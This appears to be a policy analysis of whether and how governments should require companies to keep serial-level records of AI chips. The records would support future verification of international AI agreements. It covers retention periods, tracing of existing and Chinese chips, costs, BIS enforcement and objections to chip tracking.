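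Paragraph 53 of INFCIRC/153, the IAEA's model agreement, requires states to have nuclear records kept for at least five years. Nuclear material can last for thousands of years, but the IAEA receives regular reports on it and inspects it throughout that time, so it does not have to reconstruct the accounts from old files. Chips would have no such inspections until an agreement began, so the IAEA's five-year minimum is a poor model for chip records.

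The International Tracing Instrument, which UN members adopted in 2005 to help trace small arms, has the longest specific retention periods. Paragraph 12 calls on states to keep records indefinitely if possible. Otherwise, they should keep manufacturing records for at least 30 years and all other records, including import and export records, for at least 20. The instrument is a political commitment, not a binding treaty. Its long periods make sense because a rifle can work for many decades.

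US firearms dealers could destroy their sales records after 20 years until August 2022, when a change to § 478.129 of the federal firearms regulations required them to keep the records until they closed the business. For medicines, the Drug Supply Chain Security Act requires companies to keep tracing records for at least six years after each transaction, by which time most medicines have expired.

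| Records | Legal text | Minimum period |
|---|---|---|
| US exports | EAR § 762.6 | Five years from the latest relevant event |
| US sanctions | 31 CFR § 501.601 | Ten years from the transaction; for frozen property, ten years from its release |
| Nuclear material | INFCIRC/153, paragraph 53 | Five years |
| Small arms | International Tracing Instrument, paragraph 12 | 30 years for manufacturing and 20 years for other records |
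| US firearms dealers | 27 CFR § 478.129 | Until the business closes, under the 2022 rule |
| US medicines | 21 USC § 360eee-1 | Six years from the transaction |

The periods for weapons and medicines roughly depend on how long someone can use the product. The sanctions period depends on how long the government has to punish an offense, and the five years for exports match the usual US time limit for civil penalties. A period based on time limits for penalties would be too short for chips, since an auditor needs to find a working chip even if nobody broke the law when selling it. But 20 or 30 years would be hard to justify for a product that works for about nine. The sanctions rule at least shows that US regulators can require ordinary companies to keep transaction records for ten years.

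### Three possible rules

A fixed term is the simplest rule. A law could require companies to keep AI chip records for twelve years from the last event they know of. Everyone would know the deadline, and a company could program it into its software. But the term would be the same whether the chip had been scrapped or was still working. A company would have to keep the record of a chip scrapped after two years for at least ten more, and could delete the record of a working chip if it had known of no event for twelve years.

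Alternatively, the term could start when someone certifies that the chip has been destroyed. An owner might have to keep the record for as long as the chip exists and for three years afterwards. The rule for frozen property works similarly. Starting the term at destruction would cover chips with unusually long lives and give owners a reason to obtain destruction certificates.

However, sellers would find this rule difficult to follow, because the builder that exported the server in March 2023 cannot know when someone in another country scraps it. Unless a registry published the serial numbers of destroyed chips, the builder would have to keep its records forever. Some chips will also disappear without a certificate, for example in a fire or a careless clear-out, so the rule would need a final limit of perhaps 25 years.

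The third option is a preservation order, under which the government forbids companies to delete their records and renews the order until there is an agreement. This would be the quickest option to introduce, especially if BIS used its existing power to stop companies from destroying records it has requested. It would also suit the purpose best, because companies would keep the records until inspectors needed them.

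The weakness of a temporary order is that a later government may not renew it. Suppose an order from January 2028 ran for three years and a new government let it expire in January 2031. Companies could then delete the records for 2023, 2024 and 2025 all at once, a year before the agreement in this example. A better order would continue until the government canceled it, and would require six months' notice before any company could delete its files, so that other governments and archives had time to ask for copies. Companies could reasonably object to an order with no end date, so the government might have to confirm every few years that it was still necessary.

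The next table applies each rule to the server from March 2023, assuming that its last owner certifies its destruction in April 2033.

| Rule | When companies may delete the server's records | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Present five-year rule | March 2028 | Ends before the agreement |
| Fixed term of twelve years | March 2035 | Ignores whether the chip still exists |
| Three years after certified destruction | April 2036 | Sellers may never hear of the destruction |
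| Preservation order until an agreement | When the agreement's own rules allow it | A government can cancel it or let it expire |

The rules would work best together. A preservation order could save the records that are about to expire while Congress considered a permanent law. That law could require sellers to keep records for twelve years after the sale, because they know when they sold the chip, and owners to keep records until three years after the chip is destroyed, because they know whether they still have it. A law passed after March 2028 could not recover any records the builder had already deleted.

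Companies would have to keep only the chip's record and its supporting documents for twelve years. They could delete prices and most correspondence after five years, the current retention period, so the archive would hold less sensitive information.

### Bankrupt firms and unreadable files

A duty to keep records is of little use if the company that owes it no longer exists. In a US bankruptcy, the trustee who takes over a failed firm can ask the court for permission to destroy files that cost more to store than they are worth to the creditors, and old serial numbers are worth nothing to most creditors. For small arms, paragraph 13 of the International Tracing Instrument addresses this problem by having failed companies' records go to the state, much as US gun dealers that close send theirs to ATF.

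For chips, it would be safer to deposit records regularly than to wait for a bankruptcy. By then, the company may have dismissed the staff who understood its inventory system and stopped paying for the software. If it had deposited a sealed copy every three months, at most three months of records would be missing.

Lenders could be another source of records. A bank that accepts 10,000 GPUs as collateral for a loan probably wants a list of them, and it may seize them if the borrower stops paying. The law should then treat the bank as the new owner, with the same duty to keep records. It could also require lenders to keep their lists after the borrower repays the loan, when the chips become easier to resell.

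Files can also survive but become impossible to read. In 1986 the BBC stored a survey of British life on laser discs that needed a particular player and computer. By the early 2000s few working machines were left, and researchers had to write software that imitated the old computer. Chip records could become unreadable in a similar way if a company keeps them in an inventory program's proprietary format and later switches software suppliers. The company can reduce this risk at little cost by saving a plain-text copy with an explanation of each column and checking once a year that someone can still open it.

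A converted copy of an old file will not match the deposited hash, even if all the facts in it are the same. Companies should keep the original file as well as the converted one, or calculate the hashes from plain text in the first place.

Hash functions can also become unsafe. The US government published SHA-1 as a standard in 1995, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash. If a function begins to look weak, companies can hash their old records again with a stronger one and deposit the new hash. They have to do this before anyone can forge a matching file, because a new hash cannot show which of two matching files is the original.

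## Chips already sold and sellers outside one country's law

A US record-keeping law that took effect in January 2027 would come too late for about 14 million chips that Nvidia would already have sold. The Institute for Progress estimates that companies had installed about 8.1 million of Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips by the end of 2025, including 3.56 million H100s, H200s and H800s, 1.46 million H20s and 3.1 million Blackwells. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to sell another 5.9 million AI chips in 2026. The law would also have a limited effect on companies that resell US chips abroad, and almost none on Chinese companies that design, make and sell their own.

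### Finding the chips already in use

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker and four co-authors expect existing chips to be a challenge, but think inspectors could perhaps verify the owners and locations of many of them retroactively.

That seems right for the largest owners, since the five US companies that own most of the world's AI computing power presumably know which chips they have. Scher and Thiergart also think a search for data centers may be effective for sites with more than 50,000 AI chips. Old records matter most for smaller groups of chips, which are harder to find.

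A government should start by ordering chip makers, server builders, distributors and lenders to preserve their existing records. US companies already know how to comply, because they have to suspend routine deletion when they expect a lawsuit. BIS can already require companies to preserve records it has requested, but that power probably doesn't cover domestic sales or inventories of chips that companies design for their own use. A new law could cover both. The order should take effect on the day the government announces it, since a notice period would let companies delete records first.

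Requiring current owners to register their AI chips would work even if all the old sales records were gone. A law could require every company that holds AI chips on July 1, 2027 to submit their serial numbers and locations within 90 days, regardless of when it bought them. Because the requirement would cover only what a company has now, it would not punish anyone for failing to keep records in the past.

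According to the notes to a draft treaty on If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book about the dangers of superintelligence, staged deadlines that start with the largest data centers could give states extra time to hide chips. A register could avoid much of this problem by setting one deadline for everyone to submit their lists and staging only the inspections, since submitting a list is much quicker than inspecting a data center.

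Registering old chips could also save time later. According to an estimate cited in the notes, producing new chips with secure monitoring would take four years after researchers have developed it. The notes suggest that companies could retrofit old chips in one to two years if somebody were already tracking them.

Owners who want to hide chips will not register them, so auditors also need information from the makers. Nvidia could compare the serial numbers it has issued with its warranty claims, repair tickets and support accounts. A support request from 2026 might reveal who had a chip three years after Nvidia sold it to a distributor. But a chip that never failed may have no such records. According to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an attempt to count all the computing power available to China, Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips. Support records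 would therefore be least useful for tracing these chips, which are among those auditors want to find.

Some owners may want to register their chips but fear the consequences. Suppose a cloud company in Texas bought 200 H100s from a reseller and later learned that the chips had been part of an illegal export scheme. General Prohibition 10 of the EAR bars anyone who knows of a violation involving a chip from taking part in transactions with it, as Fudan University's *The Trump Administration's New AI Export Review Shift* (2026) explains. By registering the chips, the company could create evidence against itself and make them impossible to sell or repair.

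An amnesty would have to remove both risks. BIS can already reduce penalties for companies that disclose their own violations, and it can let them keep dealing with the goods. The Internal Revenue Service's offshore disclosure programs are a precedent in tax law. About 56,000 US taxpayers used them between 2009 and 2018 and paid more than $11 billion.

An amnesty could lead smugglers to expect another one later. The government could limit the offer to chips acquired before the announcement and exclude the people who organized the smuggling. Even then, the offer would probably attract few owners in China, most of whom have little reason to fear a US court.

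The methods work best in combination. Suppose a maker's factory list contains 1,000,000 serial numbers and owners register 820,000 of them. Frozen sales files name a buyer for 140,000 of the remaining 180,000, and support files name a holder for another 10,000. Auditors would then have someone to ask about 970,000 chips and no lead on 30,000, many of which may simply have broken. (These numbers are invented.)

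### US law and foreign resellers

US officials say of their export rules that "the law follows the goods" (quoted in Avellar). A chip subject to the EAR when it leaves the United States remains so after a foreign company buys it. A reseller in Kuala Lumpur that sends 600 H100s to a buyer in China without the necessary license breaks US law, even if the reseller has never done business in the United States.

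Nvidia and the server builder are not responsible for that sale unless they knew the reseller intended it. BIS can impose a civil penalty on the reseller without another government's help. The Justice Department can bring criminal charges and ask Malaysia to extradite the people involved.

None of these powers gives BIS access to the reseller's sales ledger. Avellar points out that BIS may need the other government's formal cooperation to see it. Legal assistance treaties are of limited help because governments mostly use them in criminal cases, and an auditor tracing 600 chips that a Malaysian company lawfully resold is not investigating a crime.

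The other country may also forbid its companies to cooperate. China's Data Security Law of 2021 requires a company to get official approval before it gives data stored in China to a foreign court or law enforcement agency. A Chinese reseller could therefore face penalties at home if it complied with a US demand for its files without approval.

The United States has some leverage over companies and countries that want more of its technology. In October 2022 BIS announced it would restrict a foreign company's access to US goods if the company's government prevented a requested inspection for 60 days. By December, China had allowed enough inspections for BIS to remove about 25 Chinese companies from its list of unverified buyers. But this leverage is weak against a reseller that has closed or now gets its chips from Huawei.

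US companies could avoid part of the problem through their contracts. Nvidia could require each buyer to keep serial-level records, show them to an agreed auditor and impose the same conditions on the next buyer. A reseller that agreed to these terms before receiving the chips would have less reason to refuse later. Such contracts would cover only new sales, and a court in the reseller's country might still have to enforce them.

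### How many chips Huawei makes

Outsiders are not sure how many Chinese AI chips exist. The Institute for Progress cites two estimates of Huawei's 2025 output, measured in equivalents of Nvidia's B300, a chip worth about 3.8 H100s. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated 146,000 B300-equivalents, 54 percent more than Bloomberg's estimate of 95,000.

The Institute for Progress found a much larger disagreement across five estimates for 2025, which ranged from 40,000 to 146,000 units. The lowest probably came from the US government. Wccftech's *China’s Huawei Can Make 200,000 Advanced AI Chips In 2025 At Most* reports that Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 chips that year. If all of them were Ascend 910Cs, Huawei's best model at the time, they would equal about 40,000 B300s.

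The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage* reports that SemiAnalysis projected Huawei would make 805,000 chips, four times the official figure. Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* treated 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption. But in a 2026 report, Epoch AI also estimated that Huawei made 800,000 chips in 2025, so the high estimates now look the most plausible. Kessler's figure was for production capacity, which may exclude chips that Huawei assembled from stockpiled parts.

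The table converts the estimates of computing capacity into H100-equivalents.

| Estimate | Huawei's output in 2025 | Huawei's output in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department, reported by Wccftech | At most 200,000 chips | None given |
| Bloomberg, cited by the Institute for Progress | About 360,000 H100-equivalents | About 610,000 H100-equivalents |
| SemiAnalysis, cited by the Institute for Progress and The Decoder | 805,000 chips, or about 550,000 H100-equivalents | About 235,000 H100-equivalents |
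| Epoch AI | 800,000 chips | 1.5 million chips, or 880,000 H100-equivalents |

Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis disagreed about whether output would rise or fall in 2026, and Epoch AI's newer estimate for that year is higher than both. The Bloomberg and SemiAnalysis estimates for 2025 differ by about 190,000 H100-equivalents, which is only around 1 percent of the world's computing power but roughly a tenth of the total inside China.

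Analysts have to infer these numbers from Huawei's supplies. Epoch AI, for example, estimated how many chips Huawei's likely memory sources could support in 2026. The estimate includes 430,000 chips with memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled from abroad, and about 990,000 that probably use Chinese memory.

Auditors could use records of foreign parts to check some of Huawei's past output. By SemiAnalysis's count, Huawei stockpiled more than 2.9 million Ascend processor dies (the silicon pieces that do the calculations) made by TSMC. According to the Institute for Progress, all known teardowns of Huawei's AI chips have found TSMC dies and South Korean memory. Taiwan and South Korea could therefore preserve records that show the maximum number of chips Huawei could have built from these parts. But Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile in 2026 and depend much more on Chinese factories,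 so foreign suppliers' records will cover a shrinking share of its chips.

Auditors would also need records from many smaller Chinese companies. ChinaTalk lists nine besides Huawei that have together shipped about 1.2 million AI chips. These chips provide only about 200,000 H100-equivalents of computing power, less than a third of Huawei's. ChinaTalk could not find specifications or exact orders for some even smaller makers. Several of the companies plan to sell shares to the public, and their prospectuses may contain better shipment figures.

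An archive of US sales would cover little of China's stock of AI chips. ChinaTalk puts that stock at roughly 1.8 million H100-equivalents, with about half in Chinese-designed chips, only a quarter in chips that foreign companies sold there legally, and the rest in smuggled chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) puts the smuggled amount higher, at 660,000 H100-equivalents.

The share of AI chips in US sellers' records will probably fall further. Deng reports in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (2026) that analysts expect Chinese makers to take a much larger share of China's AI server market. Huawei is also looking for customers abroad, including in Malaysia and Egypt, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Malaysia's permit rule covers only AI chips of US origin, so it would not help auditors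 trace Huawei's chips.

### Chinese reactions to US tracking

Chinese officials have objected to US efforts to track chips. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain possible "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip, citing calls by US lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors. In May 2025, BIS had warned that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world could violate US export rules. China's commerce ministry replied that anyone who helped carry out the US measure might be breaking Chinese law.

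Fudan University's more detailed analysis, published in March 2026, discusses the Chip Security Act and a draft BIS rule that the US government withdrew that month. It argues that US regulators could become able to trace servers even at research institutions in Europe and Asia. It also says that US inspections of foreign data centers would "directly challenge the host country's judicial sovereignty and data security". Data centers would have to disclose their customers to the US government, which the analysis calls a largely one-way demand for transparency.

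These objections are about giving US officials access to foreign data centers or control over the chips inside them. They would not apply in the same way to a Chinese ministry that kept a list of chips in China. The Chinese government may already have a rough total. A reader of the ChinaTalk article pointed to a speech on a Chinese government website that put the country's AI computing power at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. If officials used the chips' speed in 16-bit calculations, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, which is close to ChinaTalk's figure for chips inside China. If they used 8-bit speed, it equals only about 800,000.

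### Parallel duties without a treaty

The United States and China could each pass a law requiring their own companies to keep chip records, without signing an agreement. Each country would keep its own files. They would need to agree informally on a few details, such as which chips to include and how to write serial numbers, so that auditors could compare the records later. Each could also regularly give the other hashes of its records.

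The United States would gain a fixed Chinese account of Huawei's production, which it could check if an agreement later gave inspectors access. This would be much better than estimates that differ by a factor of four. China would gain a similar account of chips that US companies make or buy for use in the United States. These are a large part of the world's total, and China has no legal power to demand records of them. Both governments would also learn more about their own industries, even without an agreement.

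Nuclear arms control offers a partial precedent. In September 1991, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw and destroy many of its short-range nuclear weapons, and Mikhail Gorbachev announced similar Soviet cuts eight days later. The two countries moved quickly because they did not have to negotiate a treaty. But they had no inspections, and the United States still has to estimate how many such weapons Russia has. Parallel chip records would have the same weakness at first, since neither side could be sure the other's files were complete.

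A government would take less risk by keeping chip records alone than by disarming alone, because keeping records does not require it to give up any chips. If China did nothing, the United States would still have a better account of its own chips to offer in negotiations. The main risk would be that hackers stole the records.

China might hesitate to keep a full register because it would include smuggled Nvidia chips, and a leak could help US prosecutors find the smugglers. The United States could make a Chinese register more likely by accepting one that listed each chip's present owner but not how the owner got it. Auditors could still count the chips, though they would lose some of each chip's history.

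## Whether a legal duty is worth its cost

Companies might keep enough records without a new law. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, makes an argument that lends this some support, although he does not oppose a legal duty. He considers a simple deal in which the United States and China each destroy a share of their AI chips once AI reaches a certain capability level. Inspectors can confirm that a chip no longer works far more easily than they can check what a working chip computes. Each side would only need to know roughly how many chips the other has.

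Greenblatt thinks that is achievable. He expects that nobody will start hiding chips until quite late, so normal business records will exist. He also thinks intelligence agencies could probably estimate a rival's stock to within 5 percent, which would be accurate enough for a minimal version of the deal. Governments could improve the estimate by showing each other their chips during negotiations. If he is right, a mandate would make companies pay for records that governments could mostly do without.

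### How good the estimate has to be

One critic doubts that intelligence agencies will do better than independent researchers in the next few years, and researchers' estimates of Huawei's output still differ widely. China might also reasonably distrust documents from US chip makers, and the United States might distrust Chinese ones. If a deal were urgent, neither side would have much time to resolve its doubts.

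Whether a 5 percent error is acceptable depends on the agreement. Epoch AI estimates that five US companies own at least 14 million H100-equivalents, so a 5 percent error would miss at least 700,000 of them. If both countries destroyed a third of their chips, that error would leave the United States with only about 2.5 percent more than intended. It would matter much more with a 90 percent cut. It would be far too large for the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, because a few percent of the missing chips could finish a prohibited training run within hours.

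Greenblatt's point about timing is plausible for lawful owners, though smugglers already hide their chips. But it also supports keeping records, since those that companies write before they have a reason to lie are probably the most reliable an auditor will get. The argument is weakest in assuming that these records will survive years of routine deletion until inspectors ask for them.

A mandate would not make China trust Nvidia's files, although early hashes would stop Nvidia from rewriting them later. It could also backfire if a government announced that it wanted the records for a future treaty, because a company or state laboratory that expected to break the treaty might start hiding its purchases sooner. A duty that also served export enforcement would give them less warning.

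### What companies would keep anyway

Companies have several reasons of their own to keep records of expensive equipment. The table describes common practice, which varies between companies.

| Reason | What the record usually contains | When the company might delete it |
|---|---|---|
| Tax | Cost and date of purchase, often for a whole order | About three years after the tax return for the year of disposal |
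| Warranty and repair | Serial number, fault and customer | Some time after the warranty ends |
| Insurance | Total value of the equipment at each site | After the policy and any claims end |
| Fleet management | Each chip's number, condition and server | When it retires the machines or changes software |

US tax rules already help preserve purchase records. The Internal Revenue Service tells businesses to keep records of property until the time limit for assessing tax expires for the year in which they dispose of it. A cloud company that buys servers in 2027 and scraps them in 2033 should still have proof of purchase in 2036. But an invoice for "50 servers, $16 million" is enough to show the tax authority what the servers cost, even though it doesn't identify individual chips.

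Data-center operators already track the power use and temperature of each GPU, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a defense of the bill by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group. The fleet management systems that do this have to tell the chips apart, so they can usually produce a list of them at any time. But operators have little reason to keep the list after they retire the machines, which is also when they might sell them.

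Companies also have little commercial reason to create some records an auditor would want, such as lists of the chips inside a reseller's closed servers or in a scrapped batch.

### What a mandate would add

Longer retention would be the cheapest addition, because companies would only have to keep files they already have. Recording serial numbers would take more work, mainly for server builders and resellers, but would let auditors match records from different companies. Recording resales would help most with the chips that are hardest to find, because tax and warranty records rarely show who bought a used server from its second owner.

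US export law has required this kind of follow-up before. The March 2020 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *EAR Part 762* applied it to certain goods sent to Libya under a Treasury license. The license holder had to record where in Libya it intended to use the goods, who else might have temporary access, and when the goods were used up, destroyed, re-exported or returned to the United States. A rule for AI chips could borrow much of this list. However, the Libya rule covered a small number of licensed exports, and the license holder had reason to keep track of the goods.

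The fourth addition would be a penalty for destroying records during the longer period. The maximum civil fine for an export violation is about $374,000 or twice the value of the transaction, according to the Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls*. David Peters, who leads enforcement at BIS, considers the present fines too low to deter offenders. At $40,000 per chip, $374,000 is about the price of nine chips, a trivial amount for a company hiding 5,000. Twice the value of that sale would be $400 million, but a company might dispute whether the higher limit applied to a lost file about a lawful sale. A new law could avoid the dispute by setting a fine for each chip whose record a company deliberately destroyed.

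### Official estimates of the cost

US agencies have to justify the paperwork they require, so the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly estimates the burden of its current five-year rule. *Five-Year Records Retention Requirement for Export Transactions and Boycott Actions* (2026) puts it at a total of 284 hours a year for 102,970 respondents, or about ten seconds each, with no other cost to the public.

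The estimate is so low because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) assumes that each document takes almost no time. Its 2023 statement on the same rule assumed 84 million documents a year, at one hundredth of a second each. (BIS's table gives a total of 23,358 hours, but this is an arithmetic error and the total should be about 258.) BIS reasoned that most firms keep their records electronically, so storing them for five years costs almost nothing, and that small firms with paper files have few transactions. Nobody commented when BIS asked the public about the rule that year.

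Ten seconds is too little time for organizing the files, training staff or answering an auditor. But the reasoning is sound for digital records, and it should hold for twelve years nearly as well as for five. If a chip's record took up 10 kilobytes, the records of 10 million chips would fit on an ordinary 100-gigabyte drive. Legal risk is probably a larger cost than storage. Companies delete old files partly because opponents in a lawsuit can demand them and hackers can steal them.

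BIS also noted that about 95 percent of exports under its rules need no prior government approval, and that only the exporters and other companies involved hold records of those exports. That figure covers all kinds of goods, and AI chips need licenses more often than most. Still, the government might not be able to replace records that companies delete.

Reporting takes more work than retention. BIS's licensing and reporting requirements take 97,456 hours a year for about 2.2 million respondents, according to PolicyRisk's *Commerce Seeks OK to Keep Tracking Export Shenanigans* (2026). That is over 300 times the total for the retention rule, but averages only about two and a half minutes per respondent. If a notice of a chip sale took that long, 100,000 notices a year would take about 4,400 hours. Notices with long lists of serial numbers could take much longer unless companies uploaded the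 lists automatically.

The Congressional Budget Office, or CBO (2026), which estimates the effects of bills for Congress, concluded that the Chip Security Act would impose a new duty on companies that make, sell or transfer AI chips without needing a license. They would have to give the Commerce Department information on request. CBO expected them to have this information readily available, which is more convincing for Nvidia than for a reseller that has never opened the servers it sells.

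### The burden on different companies

None of these estimates covers a duty to keep records by serial number, so the next table uses invented but fairly cautious assumptions. Staff time costs $75 an hour. The chip maker and the cloud company mostly pay for software and a few permanent staff. The server builder spends an extra minute scanning each server, and the reseller spends five minutes on each purchase and each sale.

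| Company | Chips a year | Setting up | Yearly work | First-year cost per chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large chip maker | 5,000,000 | $5 million | $4 million | $1.80 |
| Server builder | 800,000 in 100,000 servers | $2 million | $125,000 | $2.70 |
| Cloud company | 200,000 | $1 million | $600,000 | $8 |
| Small reseller | 400 in 50 servers | $6,000 | $625 | $17 |

Keeping records on a chip that went from the maker to the builder to the cloud company would cost the three companies about $12.50 in total in the first year. Even if the true cost were ten times higher, it would be less than half a percent of the price of a $30,000 chip.

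The small reseller pays over nine times as much per chip as the maker in the first year, but only about $1.60 per chip afterward. The sum is small for a firm that sells $12 million of chips a year, though such firms often have thin margins and may not have a compliance department. Their main difficulty would probably be getting the software to work by the deadline, as with small pharmacies and medicine tracing, so a later start date might help them more than a subsidy.

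The estimate leaves out the work of recording old equipment. A cloud company can read most of its chips' serial numbers with software, but a reseller with 300 used servers in a warehouse might have to switch on every one. A law could let the reseller record the servers' serial numbers at first and add the chips' serial numbers when it next tests or sells each machine.

### Whether BIS could enforce it

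The Trump administration asked Congress to raise BIS's budget to $450 million for 2027 and its staff to 1,077 positions. *More Guards, No Guides*, an analysis by the law firm Sheppard Mullin, calls this the largest one-year increase in the agency's history and notes that nearly all of it is for enforcement, not licensing support. The House Appropriations Committee's *Fiscal Year 2027 Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill* would provide the full amount, 91.5 percent more than in 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million.

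In *FY27 BIS Budget*, Kessler (2026) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that BIS's enforcement staff had more cases and leads than they could handle. The budget request would more than double the enforcement unit, from 299 positions to 669, and raise the number of enforcement officials stationed abroad from 25 to 65.

That would be enough for some useful audits. If BIS had a list to draw from, 65 officials could make 299 random checks, fewer than five each, and would probably find a false entry if 1 percent of the entries were false. But they are also responsible for every other kind of controlled export, from machine tools to aircraft parts, and could not visit every data center regularly.

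More funding may not solve BIS's problems quickly. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that BIS's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but it had no long-term workforce plan. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a critic of BIS's current leadership, wrote in a July 2026 letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026) that the Commerce Department had lost about 20 percent of its staff. License applications took an average of 62 days in 2025, up from 38 in 2023. If BIS struggles to process 30,500 applications a year, it could easily fall behind on a registry that needs a correction every time someone replaces a chip.

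Avellar expects that even $450 million would leave a gap, and favors methods that rely on private companies. For example, BIS could accredit independent auditors to check exporters' records, though no such accreditation system exists yet. Exporters would presumably pay these auditors, so BIS would have to make sure the auditors were not lenient with their clients.

Requiring companies only to keep records takes hardly any government staff. BIS estimated that the current rule costs it $140 a year, for two hours of a senior official's time. Companies might neglect their files if nobody checked them, so BIS could ask a few dozen sellers each year to produce the records of ten randomly chosen chips.

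BIS's incentives are a less obvious problem. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told a House subcommittee that new enforcement agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). An agency that has to justify its budget through fines would rather pursue a large smuggling case than a distributor with incomplete serial number records. But a treaty auditor would also need records of all lawful sales, so Congress might have to set aside money for routine checks.

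### Objections to live tracking

The public dispute about tracking chips is mostly over checking their location after sale. Nvidia has said that its chips should have no backdoors, kill switches or spyware. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that the Chip Security Act does not require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's operation, and that location software could run separately from the customer's work. Critics also compare the bill to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device with a built-in way for the government to read messages. The comparison is weak because locating a chip by measuring a signal's travel time does not reveal what the chip is computing.

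The industry also questions whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, says Nvidia's staff told him privately that the company could do the tracking (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says*, 2026). Nvidia never put this in writing and did not respond to requests for comment, but its location software makes Foster's account believable.

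Trade associations raise the more practical problem that chips in data centers with no connection to outside networks cannot respond to a distant server. The bill would let these sites use inspections or inventories instead.

None of these objections to live tracking applies to a seller's archive. A seller cannot use sales records to switch off a chip remotely, and companies have kept them for centuries. Opponents of live tracking could therefore support a legal duty to keep sales records without contradicting themselves.

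### Objections to stored records

An archive raises its own privacy problems. A location signal may only place a chip within about 50 miles, while a sales record can name the customer, the quantity and the building. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund answers privacy concerns by saying that companies would keep the location data and notify the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. That describes the bill's alerts but not its optional record of chips and their users, so a customer who worries about government access has good reason to ask how Commerce would use that record.

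Stored records can provoke strong opposition even without live tracking. The House Appropriations Committee's 2027 bill would stop the federal firearms agency from making digital images of the sales records it receives from gun dealers that have closed. Fear of a register of owners is a weaker objection to chip records, but a chip law could still reassure individuals by forbidding officials to use the records for unrelated investigations.

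Businesses have more reason to worry about competitors seeing their records than about police seeing them, because a cloud company's chip purchases could reveal its plans a year in advance. A central registry raises this concern much more than a requirement that companies keep their own records.

### Whether buyers would go elsewhere

Mike Flynn of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade group, makes the main commercial argument against the Chip Security Act in DQ India's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*. Flynn expects Chinese companies to advertise their chips as "tracking-free" if the bill passes. Governments that already worry about relying on US technology might then choose Chinese products, even slower ones. ITI would prefer Congress to give BIS more money and staff, which could help catch smugglers but would not preserve records that companies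 are free to delete.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if the United States cannot tell where its chips go, it may have to restrict exports to whole regions, which would give buyers there more reason to look for Chinese suppliers. Better checks could let the country sell more chips to trusted customers.

Neither side offers evidence of how many buyers would switch. Flynn's argument is also about live tracking and what it suggests about US control. A buyer in Jakarta would barely notice a longer retention period, since the seller already has the buyer's name on file. A duty to report every resale would be more noticeable, and some buyers might pay extra to avoid it.

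For now, those buyers have few alternatives. Huawei's expected output in 2026 is a small fraction of Nvidia's, and most of it will probably stay in China. Chinese sellers also keep business records that the Chinese government can demand, so someone would still know who had the "tracking-free" chips. The risk of losing buyers to Huawei could grow as it expands abroad, but similar duties in the United States and China would reduce that risk.

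Buyers who want to avoid records are more likely to turn to used Nvidia chips than to Huawei. A reseller that ignored the rules could sell old H100s without recording the buyer, and every new requirement on honest dealers would make buying from that reseller slightly more attractive. Nvidia and the server builders could discourage this by limiting repairs and software support to chips with up-to-date ownership records. They would also need an amnesty for buyers who had unknowingly bought an unrecorded chip.
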